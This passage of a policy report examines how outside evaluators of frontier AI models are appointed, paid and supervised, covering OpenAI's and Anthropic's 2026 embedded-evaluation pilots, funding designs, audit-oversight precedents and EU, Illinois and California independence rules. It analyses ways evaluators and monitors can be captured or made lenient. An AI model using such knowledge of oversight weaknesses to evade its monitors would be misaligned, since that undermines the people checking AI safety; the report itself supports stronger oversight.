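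A rule against printing rumours is fair, because engineers can be wrong and a public report should rest on more than one person's memory. The attestation rule also gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse. The approved list is harder to justify because it restricts what Apollo can hear as well as what it can print. An employee who suspects wrongdoing will probably not want the company told that he is looking for an outside assessor.

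Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI responded that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

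#### The dismissed researchers

OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified.

The three researchers publicly argued that the November terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants hidden, and they regard the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week no colleague could give him a good reason for the continued haggling over access after Altman's promise.

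Both accounts could be true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule for a good reason, and OpenAI can enforce a legitimate rule while also wanting to control what outsiders learn. Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without details of what the researchers shared. Still, employees who saw three colleagues lose their jobs over contact with outside evaluators may say less to Apollo, even if they are on the approved list.

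### Whether the pilots meet the pledges

Anthropic's terms for METR come close to what Amodei promised. Anthropic withholds only limited information, and many of its employees presumably cannot see customer data or legal advice either. METR reaches its own conclusions and can publish without approval. Anthropic's right to redact gives it some editorial control, but no company would let evaluators publish its security details. The November redactions are a reason to wait for the embedded team's own reports before calling the promise fulfilled.

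Extending that verdict to Anthropic's other evaluators would be wrong. An evaluator that needs the company's permission to publish does not have what Amodei described, even if there are good reasons for a trial period. Accenture's case matters most because Anthropic named Accenture first and has attached the most money to it.

OpenAI's agreements do not meet Altman's pledge of employee-like access. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to that standard. An employee could ordinarily read internal messages and speak to a colleague without first telling the company. As thezvi points out, none of the four assignments includes checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, although this was central to the idea of an embedded evaluator. OpenAI does better on publication, since Apollo can report unfavourable findings and explain how redactions affected them.

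OpenAI calls this a first phase, and the assessments could still find important things. Having capable outsiders examine deception tests for six weeks is worthwhile, even if it is not what Altman promised. The agreements may also satisfy the White House accord, which OpenAI cited when it announced them.

OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. They have not settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report while OpenAI decides how much access to give it for the second assessment.

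## Appointing, paying and supervising monitors from outside

Anthropic and OpenAI chose every evaluator they gave access to during the autumn of 2026. A regulator, a fund or an insurer could choose evaluators instead, but each has interests of its own, so this would replace the evaluator's tie to the company with a tie to whoever appointed it.

| Design | Who appoints the monitor | Where the money comes from | What it cuts | New tie |
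|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Regulator, or a random draw | Assessed party at a fixed fee, or a levy | The client's power to hire someone gentler next time | The monitor needs to stay on the regulator's list |
| Pooled industry fund | The fund's managers | AI companies together | Most of one company's hold over a monitor's income | The monitor depends on a fund that the industry finances |
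| Donations | Nobody, though a company must agree to let the monitor in | Foundations and individuals | The fee | Donors' priorities |
| Government evaluator | The government | Taxpayers | The fee and the hope of repeat business | Ministers set the budget and the agenda |
| Insurer | The insurer | Assessed party, through its premium | The monitor's freedom to be wrong at no cost to its employer | The insurer wants to keep its customer |
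| Licensed private regulator | Assessed party, from a list the state approves | Assessed party | The freedom to hire just anyone | The monitor needs its licence as well as its clients |

### Assignment by a regulator or by lot

Under assignment, an AI company that needed an assessment would apply to a regulator. The regulator would pick an evaluator from an approved list, collect a set fee from the company and pass it to the evaluator. The Gujarat reformers included a random draw among their reforms. Nobody can lobby a random draw. A regulator who picks by hand can match the evaluator to the job, but may also favour evaluators who cause little trouble.

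Choosing monitors by lottery works best when many of them are interchangeable. In frontier AI there are few, and they specialise. SecureBio knows biology and Apollo studies deception, so a lottery between them would make no sense. If three organisations can test a model for deception, but one helped to design the company's safeguards and another is busy until March, only one is left to choose. A regulator could lengthen the list by admitting weaker evaluators, but their reports might not be very useful.

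Outside appointment can leave audits unfinished if the auditors lack capacity. A company called Public Sector Audit Appointments chooses the auditors of nearly all English local councils and sets the fees. Auditors finished only 1% of the 2022–23 audits by the September 2023 deadline. Outside appointment was not the only cause, since the firms were short of qualified staff and already had a backlog, but it meant that a council whose auditor was late could not simply hire another. Such a delay would be worse in AI, because a company might replace the model before the report on it appears.

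### A pooled industry fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Assessors would rotate after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting attempts to interfere with their work.

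Suppose five companies each pay $20 million a year into a fund, and one evaluator receives $10 million of the total. If a company resents that evaluator's report and stops contributing, the fund loses a fifth of its income. If the fund then cuts all its payments by the same proportion, the evaluator loses $2 million. If the company had hired the evaluator directly, it could have withdrawn all $10 million.

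Pooling therefore removes most of a single company's leverage but does much less to counter interests the companies share. All five might prefer cheap, narrow tests, and a fund that relies on voluntary contributions would struggle to require anything else. A levy required by law would stop companies from leaving the fund. Either way, each company would still decide what to show the fund's evaluator unless the fund's rules or the law guaranteed access.

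#### What 0.05% would buy

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Capital spending is money for long-lived assets such as data centres. When they wrote in July 2025, the top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million.

Spending has since grown quickly. In July 2026 SiliconANGLE reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned capital spending of $195–205 billion for the year. At the middle of that range, Alphabet's contribution would be

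$200 billion × 0.0005 = $100 million.

This is an upper limit, because many of Alphabet's data centres also serve search, YouTube and cloud customers. If half of the spending counted, Alphabet would owe $50 million.

Either sum is large by evaluators' standards. METR took six months to raise commitments of about $71 million. Epoch AI's *Support Us* page lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026, by far the largest of the recent grants it shows from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. A single contribution from Alphabet could exceed METR's total or Epoch AI's grant.

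Finding enough evaluators to hire would be harder. METR had about 35 employees and was offering salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, and Barnes said that it lacked talent rather than money. If each evaluator cost $1 million a year including overheads, $100 million would pay for 100 of them for a year, nearly three times METR's staff. In the short run, much of the money would probably go to raising the pay of people who already do this work.

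Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, takes a different view in CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), saying that "to a degree, the problem, as always, is money" because evaluators need a viable business model. He and Barnes may both be right, since METR has generous donors but a university group that wants to start testing models may have none. A fund that paid for training would help with both shortages.

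A levy on capital spending could also charge Alphabet many times more than a rival with equally capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, and rent is usually a running cost rather than capital spending. Basing the levy on the computing power each company uses, whether owned or rented, would avoid this.

### Donors

METR, which accepts donations, says independent funding has let it pursue the research it finds most promising. It lists the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street among its supporters.

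But donors cannot give METR access to the companies it assesses. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR's need for good relationships with companies shaped the pilot's design, including the offer of a "silent exit" to participants. The same need affected smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest.

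Donors also have aims, and many who fund AI evaluation belong to or sympathise with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good and takes the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked for these links. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members grew with funding from the same sources and have people in common. Rajiv Dattani, for instance, sits on METR's board, was its chief operating officer and was a founding adviser at Transluce.

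Some overlap is unavoidable in such a small field, and it doesn't show that anyone slanted a report. Any influence from donors' fears should make METR's findings more alarming, yet METR concluded that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. Donors more plausibly influence what evaluators study. Those who worry about catastrophe will tend to fund tests of deception and bioweapons, so a hospital that wants to know whether a model misreads older women's scans may find that nobody has tested for it.

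If two evaluators with the same main donor both call a model safe, their agreement is also somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between evaluators with separate funding. Epoch AI's listed grants from Coefficient Giving in 2026 come to about $26 million, and an evaluator can be as reluctant to displease a donor on that scale as it would be to displease a large client. Evaluators can reduce the problem by publishing their donors' names and the share of income each donor provides.

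### Government evaluators

Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute, which hires its own testers, so no AI company can cut the testers' pay. In 2023 the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute, more than most nonprofits ever receive.

No British law makes a company hand over an unreleased model for testing, so the institute depends on companies' consent, much as METR does. It probably has a stronger bargaining position than METR, because a company that refused a government tester might prompt ministers to write a law, and because the institute can handle classified information about weapons that a nonprofit would never see. It is less able to compete on pay, since few civil services can offer anything close to $503,000.

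Political support can change quickly. In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" in the institute's name with "Security" and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A few months later, the US Commerce Department renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. There were respectable arguments for both changes, but they show that politicians can change what a government evaluator examines without altering any of its reports.

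The department that houses the British institute also wants AI companies to invest in Britain, and in 2025 it signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. It is in a similar position to the councils that both build and inspect housing. Others in the department might not welcome a finding that embarrassed OpenAI.

Parliament could weaken this tie by giving the institute a multi-year budget, a director whom ministers could not easily dismiss, and a legal right to see models and publish findings. These changes would make the institute more like a bank regulator, but the New York Fed's experience suggests that the institute's staff might still defer to the companies whose engineers they relied on for explanations.

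### Insurers who inspect

In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several. More than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers. Koivula and Tlaie describe it as the start of the first TÜV, one of Germany's well-known inspection bodies. A year later, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began selling both services in Connecticut.

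An insurer's inspector works for a company that loses money if her report is wrong. Suppose a factory is insured for $200 million and has a 2% chance each year of an explosion that would lead to a claim for the full amount, so the insurer's expected payout is $4 million a year. She finds a corroded plate, and replacing it halves the risk, which reduces the expected payout by $2 million a year. If she overlooked the plate to please the factory's manager, her own employer would miss out on that saving.

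An essay from the Institute for Law & AI describes insurers as private regulators. Insurers want to lower risks because lower risks allow cheaper premiums, which attract customers, and because they keep whatever they save on claims once they have sold a policy. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and devices that record how people drive. The essay's author works for a company that insures AI, so the essay is partly describing that company's product. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which the institute republished, proposes compulsory liability insurance for AI developers as an alternative to certifiers whom developers choose and pay. Developers could presumably still choose their insurer, but a lenient insurer would risk its own capital.

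The argument is strong for losses that the insurer would have to pay, but policies have limits. If a disaster would cost $20 billion and the policy covers $200 million, a safeguard that cut the yearly risk by one percentage point would be worth $200 million a year to society but only $2 million to the insurer. Insurers would therefore pay for too little inspection of the worst risks. Developers would also buy too little cover if it were voluntary, because bankruptcy already limits what they can lose and they may expect the government to step in after a catastrophe. That is a good reason to make the insurance compulsory, but compulsory policies would still have limits.

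Insurers also know less about AI failures than they did about boiler explosions, which happened often enough for them to learn the causes. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the controls those customers describe exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify customers' security. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have responded to AI by asking regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes made by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

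So insurers would need good evaluators before they could do much to discipline AI companies, and they would be hiring from the same small group as everyone else. They would also have little reason to publish their findings, which would help rival insurers set their prices. The hospital would learn that a model was insured, and perhaps for how much, but not what the insurer had found.

### Licensed private regulators

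The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes "regulatory markets", in which the state would set the outcome it wants, for example that a model almost never gives working help with a biological weapon. The state would license private organisations as regulators, and every AI developer would have to buy oversight from one of them. The regulators would write detailed rules, test models against them and compete for developers' business.

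AI Frontiers criticises the design but also summarises the case for it. The argument is that legislators understand AI systems less well than the companies that build them, and that rules fixed in advance cannot keep up with the technology. Competing private regulators could hire specialists and rewrite their tests in a week. The policy writer Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version, in which developers who opted in would gain protection from some lawsuits. The nonprofit Fathom turned his idea into model legislation, and lawmakers in several states, including California, have taken up versions of it.

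One objection is that developers would pick the most lenient regulator. New York garages passed more cars on emissions tests when they had more competitors nearby, and AI developers have much more money at stake than those drivers did.

Supporters reply that the state can withdraw a licence. The earlier calculation assumed that a lenient monitor would lose all its other clients once they found out. The reply has some force because revocation would bring about that loss, since a monitor cannot sell its services without a licence.

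But the state would have to notice the leniency first, which is hard to do from outcomes alone when disasters are rare. Suppose that developers under a strict regulator have a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and those under a lenient one have a 3% chance. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 90% under the strict regulator and 74% under the lenient one. A state that judged the regulators by results would probably renew both licences. To tell them apart, it would have to check their work directly, which requires some of the expertise that private regulators were supposed to supply.

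The threat is also less believable when there are few licence holders. If three private regulators oversee the whole industry, closing one leaves a third of the industry without oversight, or halts that third's releases. Prosecutors faced a similar difficulty after Andersen's collapse left only four large audit firms. In 2005 KPMG admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters but avoided a criminal trial by agreeing to pay $456 million. A state could more easily use lesser penalties, such as a six-month ban on new clients.

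### Accreditation, liability and repeat tests

Someone has to check that evaluators are competent, no matter who appoints them. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that he would start with accreditation, because clients cannot tell from outside who can do the work.

But an accreditor needs a standard to check against, and Brown also says that nothing yet defines sufficient testing. An accreditor could currently examine an evaluator's conflict-of-interest rules, computer security and records, but could not say with much confidence whether the evaluator's deception test detects deception. Accreditors also usually charge the organisations they accredit, which recreates the payment problem. European law reduces this problem by allowing each country only one national accreditation body, so inspectors cannot choose a more lenient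 one in their own country.

Liability is imposed after harm has occurred. The Lacrosse tribunal held a building surveyor liable for a third of the damage, which presumably led other surveyors to read cladding specifications more carefully. For AI, Fathom says it is almost entirely unresolved who is liable when a model passes an evaluation and later causes harm. Unlimited liability would be a mistake, because it would deter newcomers the field needs, and an evaluator with $10 million could not pay a $1 billion claim. It might also lead evaluators to write reports too cautious to be useful. A more workable rule would hold evaluators liable for invented results and careless work, up to an insured limit, and protect them when a competent test missed something.

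Backchecks catch fabricated results and careless work sooner. A second evaluator could repeat a few of the tests that a report's conclusion depends on, without the first evaluator knowing in advance which ones. Repeating the whole assessment would be too expensive, since one like METR's first November assessment at Anthropic takes months.

AI models complicate the comparison because they can answer the same question differently each time. If the first evaluator finds that a model refused 95 of 100 dangerous requests and the second finds 88, the gap could be due to chance. With 1,000 requests each, chance would be very unlikely to explain the same percentage gap. The company also has to keep the tested version available for the second evaluator. A backcheck would have been impossible for the main model in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had locked it away.

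### The US audit oversight board

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) as a full-time inspector of the firms that audit American listed companies. Before that, audit firms mostly reviewed one another. Listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory levy, so audit firms cannot withhold its money. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would have the power to revoke accreditation, and its standards would need final government approval.

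The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it audits at least 100 listed companies, and other firms at least once every three years. Inspectors choose some of the firm's audits and read the files. They record a serious deficiency when the auditor did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency:

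| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The PCAOB put the rate across all the firms it inspected at 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. In a separate programme for auditors of brokerage firms, inspectors found faults in 66% of the audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

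Inspectors mostly pick the riskier audits, so these rates do not describe audits in general. The PCAOB (2026) also cautions in its report on Deloitte that a deficiency does not mean the company's accounts were wrong. An auditor who never counted the stock in a warehouse has done poor work even if it was all there. Still, without these inspections hardly anyone outside the firms would have known how often the work was deficient.

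#### Better audits or softer inspectors

The four largest firms, the Big Four, audit companies that make up about 80% of the American stock market's value. Their combined rate fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025, a drop too large to be chance. Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) suggests that the board, or possibly the SEC, removed findings, but acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process. The House of Representatives had voted to abolish the PCAOB, though the Senate removed the clause. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and required it to shed staff. Continuing the earlier trend would have brought the Big Four's rate down to between 14% and 17%. Audit firms can also contest draft findings before publication,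 and the four 2025 reports are dated up to two months apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date.

Enforcement also fell. The PCAOB finalised 28 cases against auditors in 2025 before its chair left in July, and five in the rest of the year, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026). That is a steep drop, even allowing for the slowdown that usually follows a change of leadership.

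The evidence is inconclusive. The Big Four were improving before the new members arrived, and inspectors had not become lenient with everyone, since they reported faults in two-thirds of brokerage audits. But small brokerage auditors have little influence in Washington, so inspectors could have been strict with them and lenient with the Big Four. Inspectors may also have picked easier audits in 2025, which would lower the rate of reported faults even if no one deleted a finding.

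Audit firms have also influenced the PCAOB in less political ways. In the 2010s KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, partly from a PCAOB employee who hoped to get a job at KPMG. KPMG staff then went back and improved the files for those audits. In 2019 the firm agreed to pay $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over staff cheating on training exams.

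A board that inspected AI evaluators would have the same weaknesses and some worse ones. It would need inspectors who understood frontier models, and both the evaluators and the AI companies could offer them better-paid jobs. A levy fixed by law and long, staggered terms for its members would make the board harder for one administration to control, though Congress could still abolish it.

Over the next few years, investors will get a rough check on the Big Four's figures by seeing whether companies whose 2025 audits looked sound have to correct their accounts. An AI board's leniency might stay hidden much longer, because no company routinely publishes corrections to safety evaluations.

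## Independence rules for evaluators of frontier AI

Neither the United States nor the EU had an oversight board for AI evaluators by late 2026, but both had begun to define which evaluators count as independent. The main texts differed in legal force:

- The EU's Code of Practice already applied to the AI companies that had signed it.
- Illinois had passed a law requiring annual audits from 2028, and California had passed rules for auditors that take effect in stages up to 2029.
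- New York's frontier AI law was due to take effect in January 2027, without an audit requirement.
- Two members of Congress had published a draft bill that would require audits twice a year.
- The White House accord was voluntary, and the proposals from AI companies and researchers bound nobody.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models and to reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The Act does not require outside evaluators, but the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, requires them for companies that choose the Code to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, and Meta refused.

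Signatories to the Code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model, in addition to the company's own tests. A company can skip the independent tests if the model is at least as safe as a reference model whose risks are already known to be acceptable. It can also skip them if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint one. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

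The exception for safe models probably matters little for a flagship release, which is usually more capable than any earlier model. The exception for failed searches is more worrying because the company runs the search. Suppose it offers evaluators three weeks with the model and insists on approving their report. If the two best groups refuse, the company might claim it could find nobody. The Code requires adequate access, information and time, so officials could challenge the three-week limit, but they would first have to learn about the refusals.

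Under the Code, an independent evaluator has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reaches its conclusions free of the company's control. The Code doesn't set a threshold for financial dependence, which leaves room for argument about evaluators that fall between one earning 2% of its income from the company, which is hardly dependent, and one earning 60%, which is.

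The Code is more specific about researchers who study a model after its release. Companies must give some of them free access, including to a version with few safeguards, and may not retaliate against those who follow the company's disclosure policy. That policy can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These rules give researchers much of the safe harbour that Longpre and his co-authors wanted.

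### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the only state that requires frontier AI companies to hire an independent auditor, under a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The law otherwise resembles those of California and New York (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must arrange their first audit from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

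The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a company from hiring an auditor if either has "a financial interest in the other party". The company may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results.

The ban is useful in both directions because an AI company that owned 20% of a small evaluator could influence it as a shareholder, even if the evaluator owned no stake in the company. But the ban might not apply if the AI company's parent owned the 20%, because the Act includes affiliates in a company's revenue but doesn't mention them in the test of independence.

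The Act also doesn't define "financial interest". Shares clearly count, but a consulting contract might not, because accountants usually treat investments in a client and business dealings with it as separate kinds of ties. The Act requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and accountants' standards include independence. A court might therefore read a broader test into the Act, but a company choosing its auditor in 2028 would have to guess whether a court would do so.

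Disclosure may not fill this gap. The audit report must describe the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest and list any conflicts of the people who worked on the audit, but the wording does not clearly cover the firm's own conflicts. An audit firm whose employees hold no shares in a company could arguably omit that its consulting division earns $30 million a year from that company.

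#### What the Illinois auditor checks

The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks. A framework is the company's own published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. If a company promised in its framework to test whether each of its models could help with biological weapons, but set the danger threshold far too high, the auditor could still truthfully report that the company ran the test and applied its threshold. PwC's examinations of Facebook's privacy programme were narrow in much the same way.

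However, the same section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. An auditor who took this ban seriously would have to examine whether good evidence supported the company's public safety claims. That could make the audit much more valuable than a paperwork check, but a company could also hire an auditor who reads the section narrowly.

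The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. Those limits protect secrets, but an auditor without notes will struggle to defend a finding that the company disputes a year later.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish it with a summary. It may redact only what it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey the law. It must also describe and justify its redactions as far as those concerns allow. The company therefore cannot suppress the whole report, but no neutral party settles disputes over what counts as a trade secret. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive redacted copies, so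 the officials who enforce the Act may at first see no more of the report than the public does.

The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If one evaluator costs $1 million a year, an audit by six people over four months would cost $2 million, twice the maximum fine for skipping the first audit. Bad publicity would probably deter a well-known company more than the fine would.

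### California's two laws

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate experts it considers fit to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 sets rules of conduct for auditors. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls SB 813 a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments. But the law does not require any company to hire one of these experts, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

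#### Designation under SB 813

By January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider whether an applicant:

- has no operational or management dependence on the assessed party or its affiliates
- is otherwise free from the assessed party's control in reaching conclusions
- manages its conflicts so that financial relationships do not affect its judgement

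The first two criteria closely resemble the EU Code's definition but omit financial dependence. SB 813 covers payment separately and lets the assessed party pay "reasonable market rates" as long as payment doesn't depend on the results. An organisation that earns 90% of its income from one AI company could therefore qualify if the agency believed the money did not influence it. Under IESBA's definition of independence, the agency would also have to consider how this looks to an informed outsider.

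The agency can develop stricter criteria than these. To help, it must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know how testing works, but their employers will be choosing among the organisations that meet the criteria. Although they compete, these companies may all prefer criteria that do not disqualify anyone for consulting for them.

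SB 813 gives the agency some continuing control. The agency can suspend or end a designation over conflicts of interest that impair independence. Each organisation must also report yearly on relevant changes in its funding and governance, so the agency would find out if, for example, an evaluator began the year with ten donors and ended it with one AI company as its main customer.

An audit under a standard the agency identified can also be used as evidence in a lawsuit over harm from AI, though it does not decide the case. This gives companies a reason to buy audits voluntarily. It also makes a favourable report more valuable, and a company that expects to be sued will not look for the auditor most likely to find fault.

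#### Rules of conduct under AB 1405

Of these laws, AB 1405 has the most detailed independence test. Its final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars an audit if the auditor has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that "would reasonably be expected" to impair its independence or objectivity. A reasonable audit fee does not by itself disqualify the auditor. An auditor also may not evaluate work that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client. This ban has no time limit, unlike the Digital Services Act's 12-month limit on related services.

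Earlier drafts barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law is weaker and bans seeking or accepting a job there only while the person is working on the audit, so a lead auditor could apply as soon as she finishes. Someone who had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit must wait 12 months after leaving before working on the audit. This would apply to a former safety engineer but not a former payroll clerk.

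From January 2029, anyone who conducts a "covered AI audit" in California must register with the state, which can investigate complaints and remove auditors. The term covers only audits of the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. It would include checking whether a company had followed the safety framework that California requires, but probably not testing, at a company's invitation, whether a new model deceives people. Most of what METR, Apollo and Transluce agreed to do inside AI companies in 2026 would therefore probably fall outside the law's strongest independence rules.

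Licensed accountants can satisfy AB 1405's independence rules by following their own profession's rules, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This avoids making accountants follow two codes, and their code has been in use for decades. But for examinations of this kind, the accountants' code generally lets a firm sell the client advice on other matters, so an accounting firm might be able to keep a consulting contract that would disqualify a specialist AI evaluator.

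AB 1405 requires the auditor to list gaps in its evidence and access, but only in the report it gives to the client. The law does not require the client to share that report with anyone else.

### States without audit mandates and the federal draft

An earlier version of SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed. The committee counted several other California bills that had lost similar requirements or had failed by July 2026.

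New York's RAISE Act, as finally amended, has no audit requirement either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the New York, California and Illinois laws as sharing one template. Under that template, a large developer explains how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and reports how far they were involved in assessing each new model. A developer could truthfully report that an outside group spent two days on a model, or that no outsider was involved. These reports let a hospital, for example, compare companies, but the template sets no standards for the third parties' independence.

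In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which would go much further than the state laws. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license verification organisations, set their conflict-of-interest rules and receive their results. Large developers would have to hire a licensed organisation twice a year and give it timely access to staff, records and unredacted documents.

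The draft would let the company choose the organisation, as in Gillian Hadfield's regulatory markets. But the Center would see every audit's results, so it could notice if one organisation approved almost everything. In Illinois, by contrast, the state receives only the company's redacted copy.

### Voluntary texts and proposals

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes what the largest AI companies were doing before the new laws. Developers choose the timing and depth of these assessments based on what they expect to be most informative. The Forum lists "independence of judgment" among the features of an effective assessment, but presents its report as an account of current practice rather than a set of standards.

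The report divides outside assessments by function. An assessor may check the company's own tests, test the model by different methods, or add expertise and staff that the company lacks. An assessor who adds staff is useful but works much like a contractor, and ISO would count the work as first-party if the company controlled it. If a safety report mentions only "third-party assessment", readers can't tell which function the assessors served.

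The Forum also says that reviews of a company's methods are most valuable early, while the company can still change them. This is good engineering advice, but it can create a self-review threat. For example, a biologist who suggests improvements to a test and later reviews that test is partly judging her own suggestions. A company could avoid this by hiring different people for the second review.

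An evaluator that the company chose, paid and edited could apparently satisfy the White House accord, which sets no terms for independent evaluation.

#### Anthropic's proposal for a law

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a law requiring developers to engage an independent evaluator regularly. The California committee's analysis quotes the terms at length. The evaluator would have no financial interest in the developer, and the individual reviewers would have no major conflicts of interest. Evaluators could generally publish anything except confidential information, including criticism of how the company behaved during the review. Government or pooled funding would keep them financially independent of any one developer.

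These publication terms are stronger than those in any of the state laws, and stronger than those for METR's review that spring, over which Anthropic itself held a veto. The conflict test is weaker than it looks because it applies only to the individual reviewers. Accenture might pass it if the reviewers from Faculty had no stake in Claude's sales, even if another part of the firm earned large sums from installing Claude.

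#### Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose that audit reports state how much confidence readers should place in them, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly judge a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-1 matches the best current practice and the most advanced developers should aim for AAL-2 soon. Auditors at AAL-4 could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

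Under the Illinois law, two companies could each publish an "independent audit", one based on documents that the company picked and the other on interviews and internal records. A reader who saw AAL-1 on the first report and AAL-2 on the second would know that the second deserved more trust. However, the levels measure what the auditor could verify, and a well-informed auditor can still have a reason to be lenient.

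Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards for independence, including compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people moving between AI companies and auditors in either direction. They want auditors to choose their own measures instead of validating the company's. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence conclusions. Boards and executives, and sometimes regulators, would receive the full report, while the public might get a redacted version.

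Many of the 48 listed authors work for groups that would gain from more auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They also have the most experience of what companies refuse to show. The cooling-off periods they call for would make their own hiring harder, so they are not simply asking for business.

### The texts compared

In the table, "Silent" means that the text has no specific rule on the point.

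| Text and status | Appointment | Payment | Other business | Staff moves | Access | Publication | Supervision of evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (in operation for signatories) | Company, with an exception if its search fails | No financial dependence | No financial, operational or management dependence | Silent | Adequate access, information and time | Delay limited for researchers who study released models | Silent |
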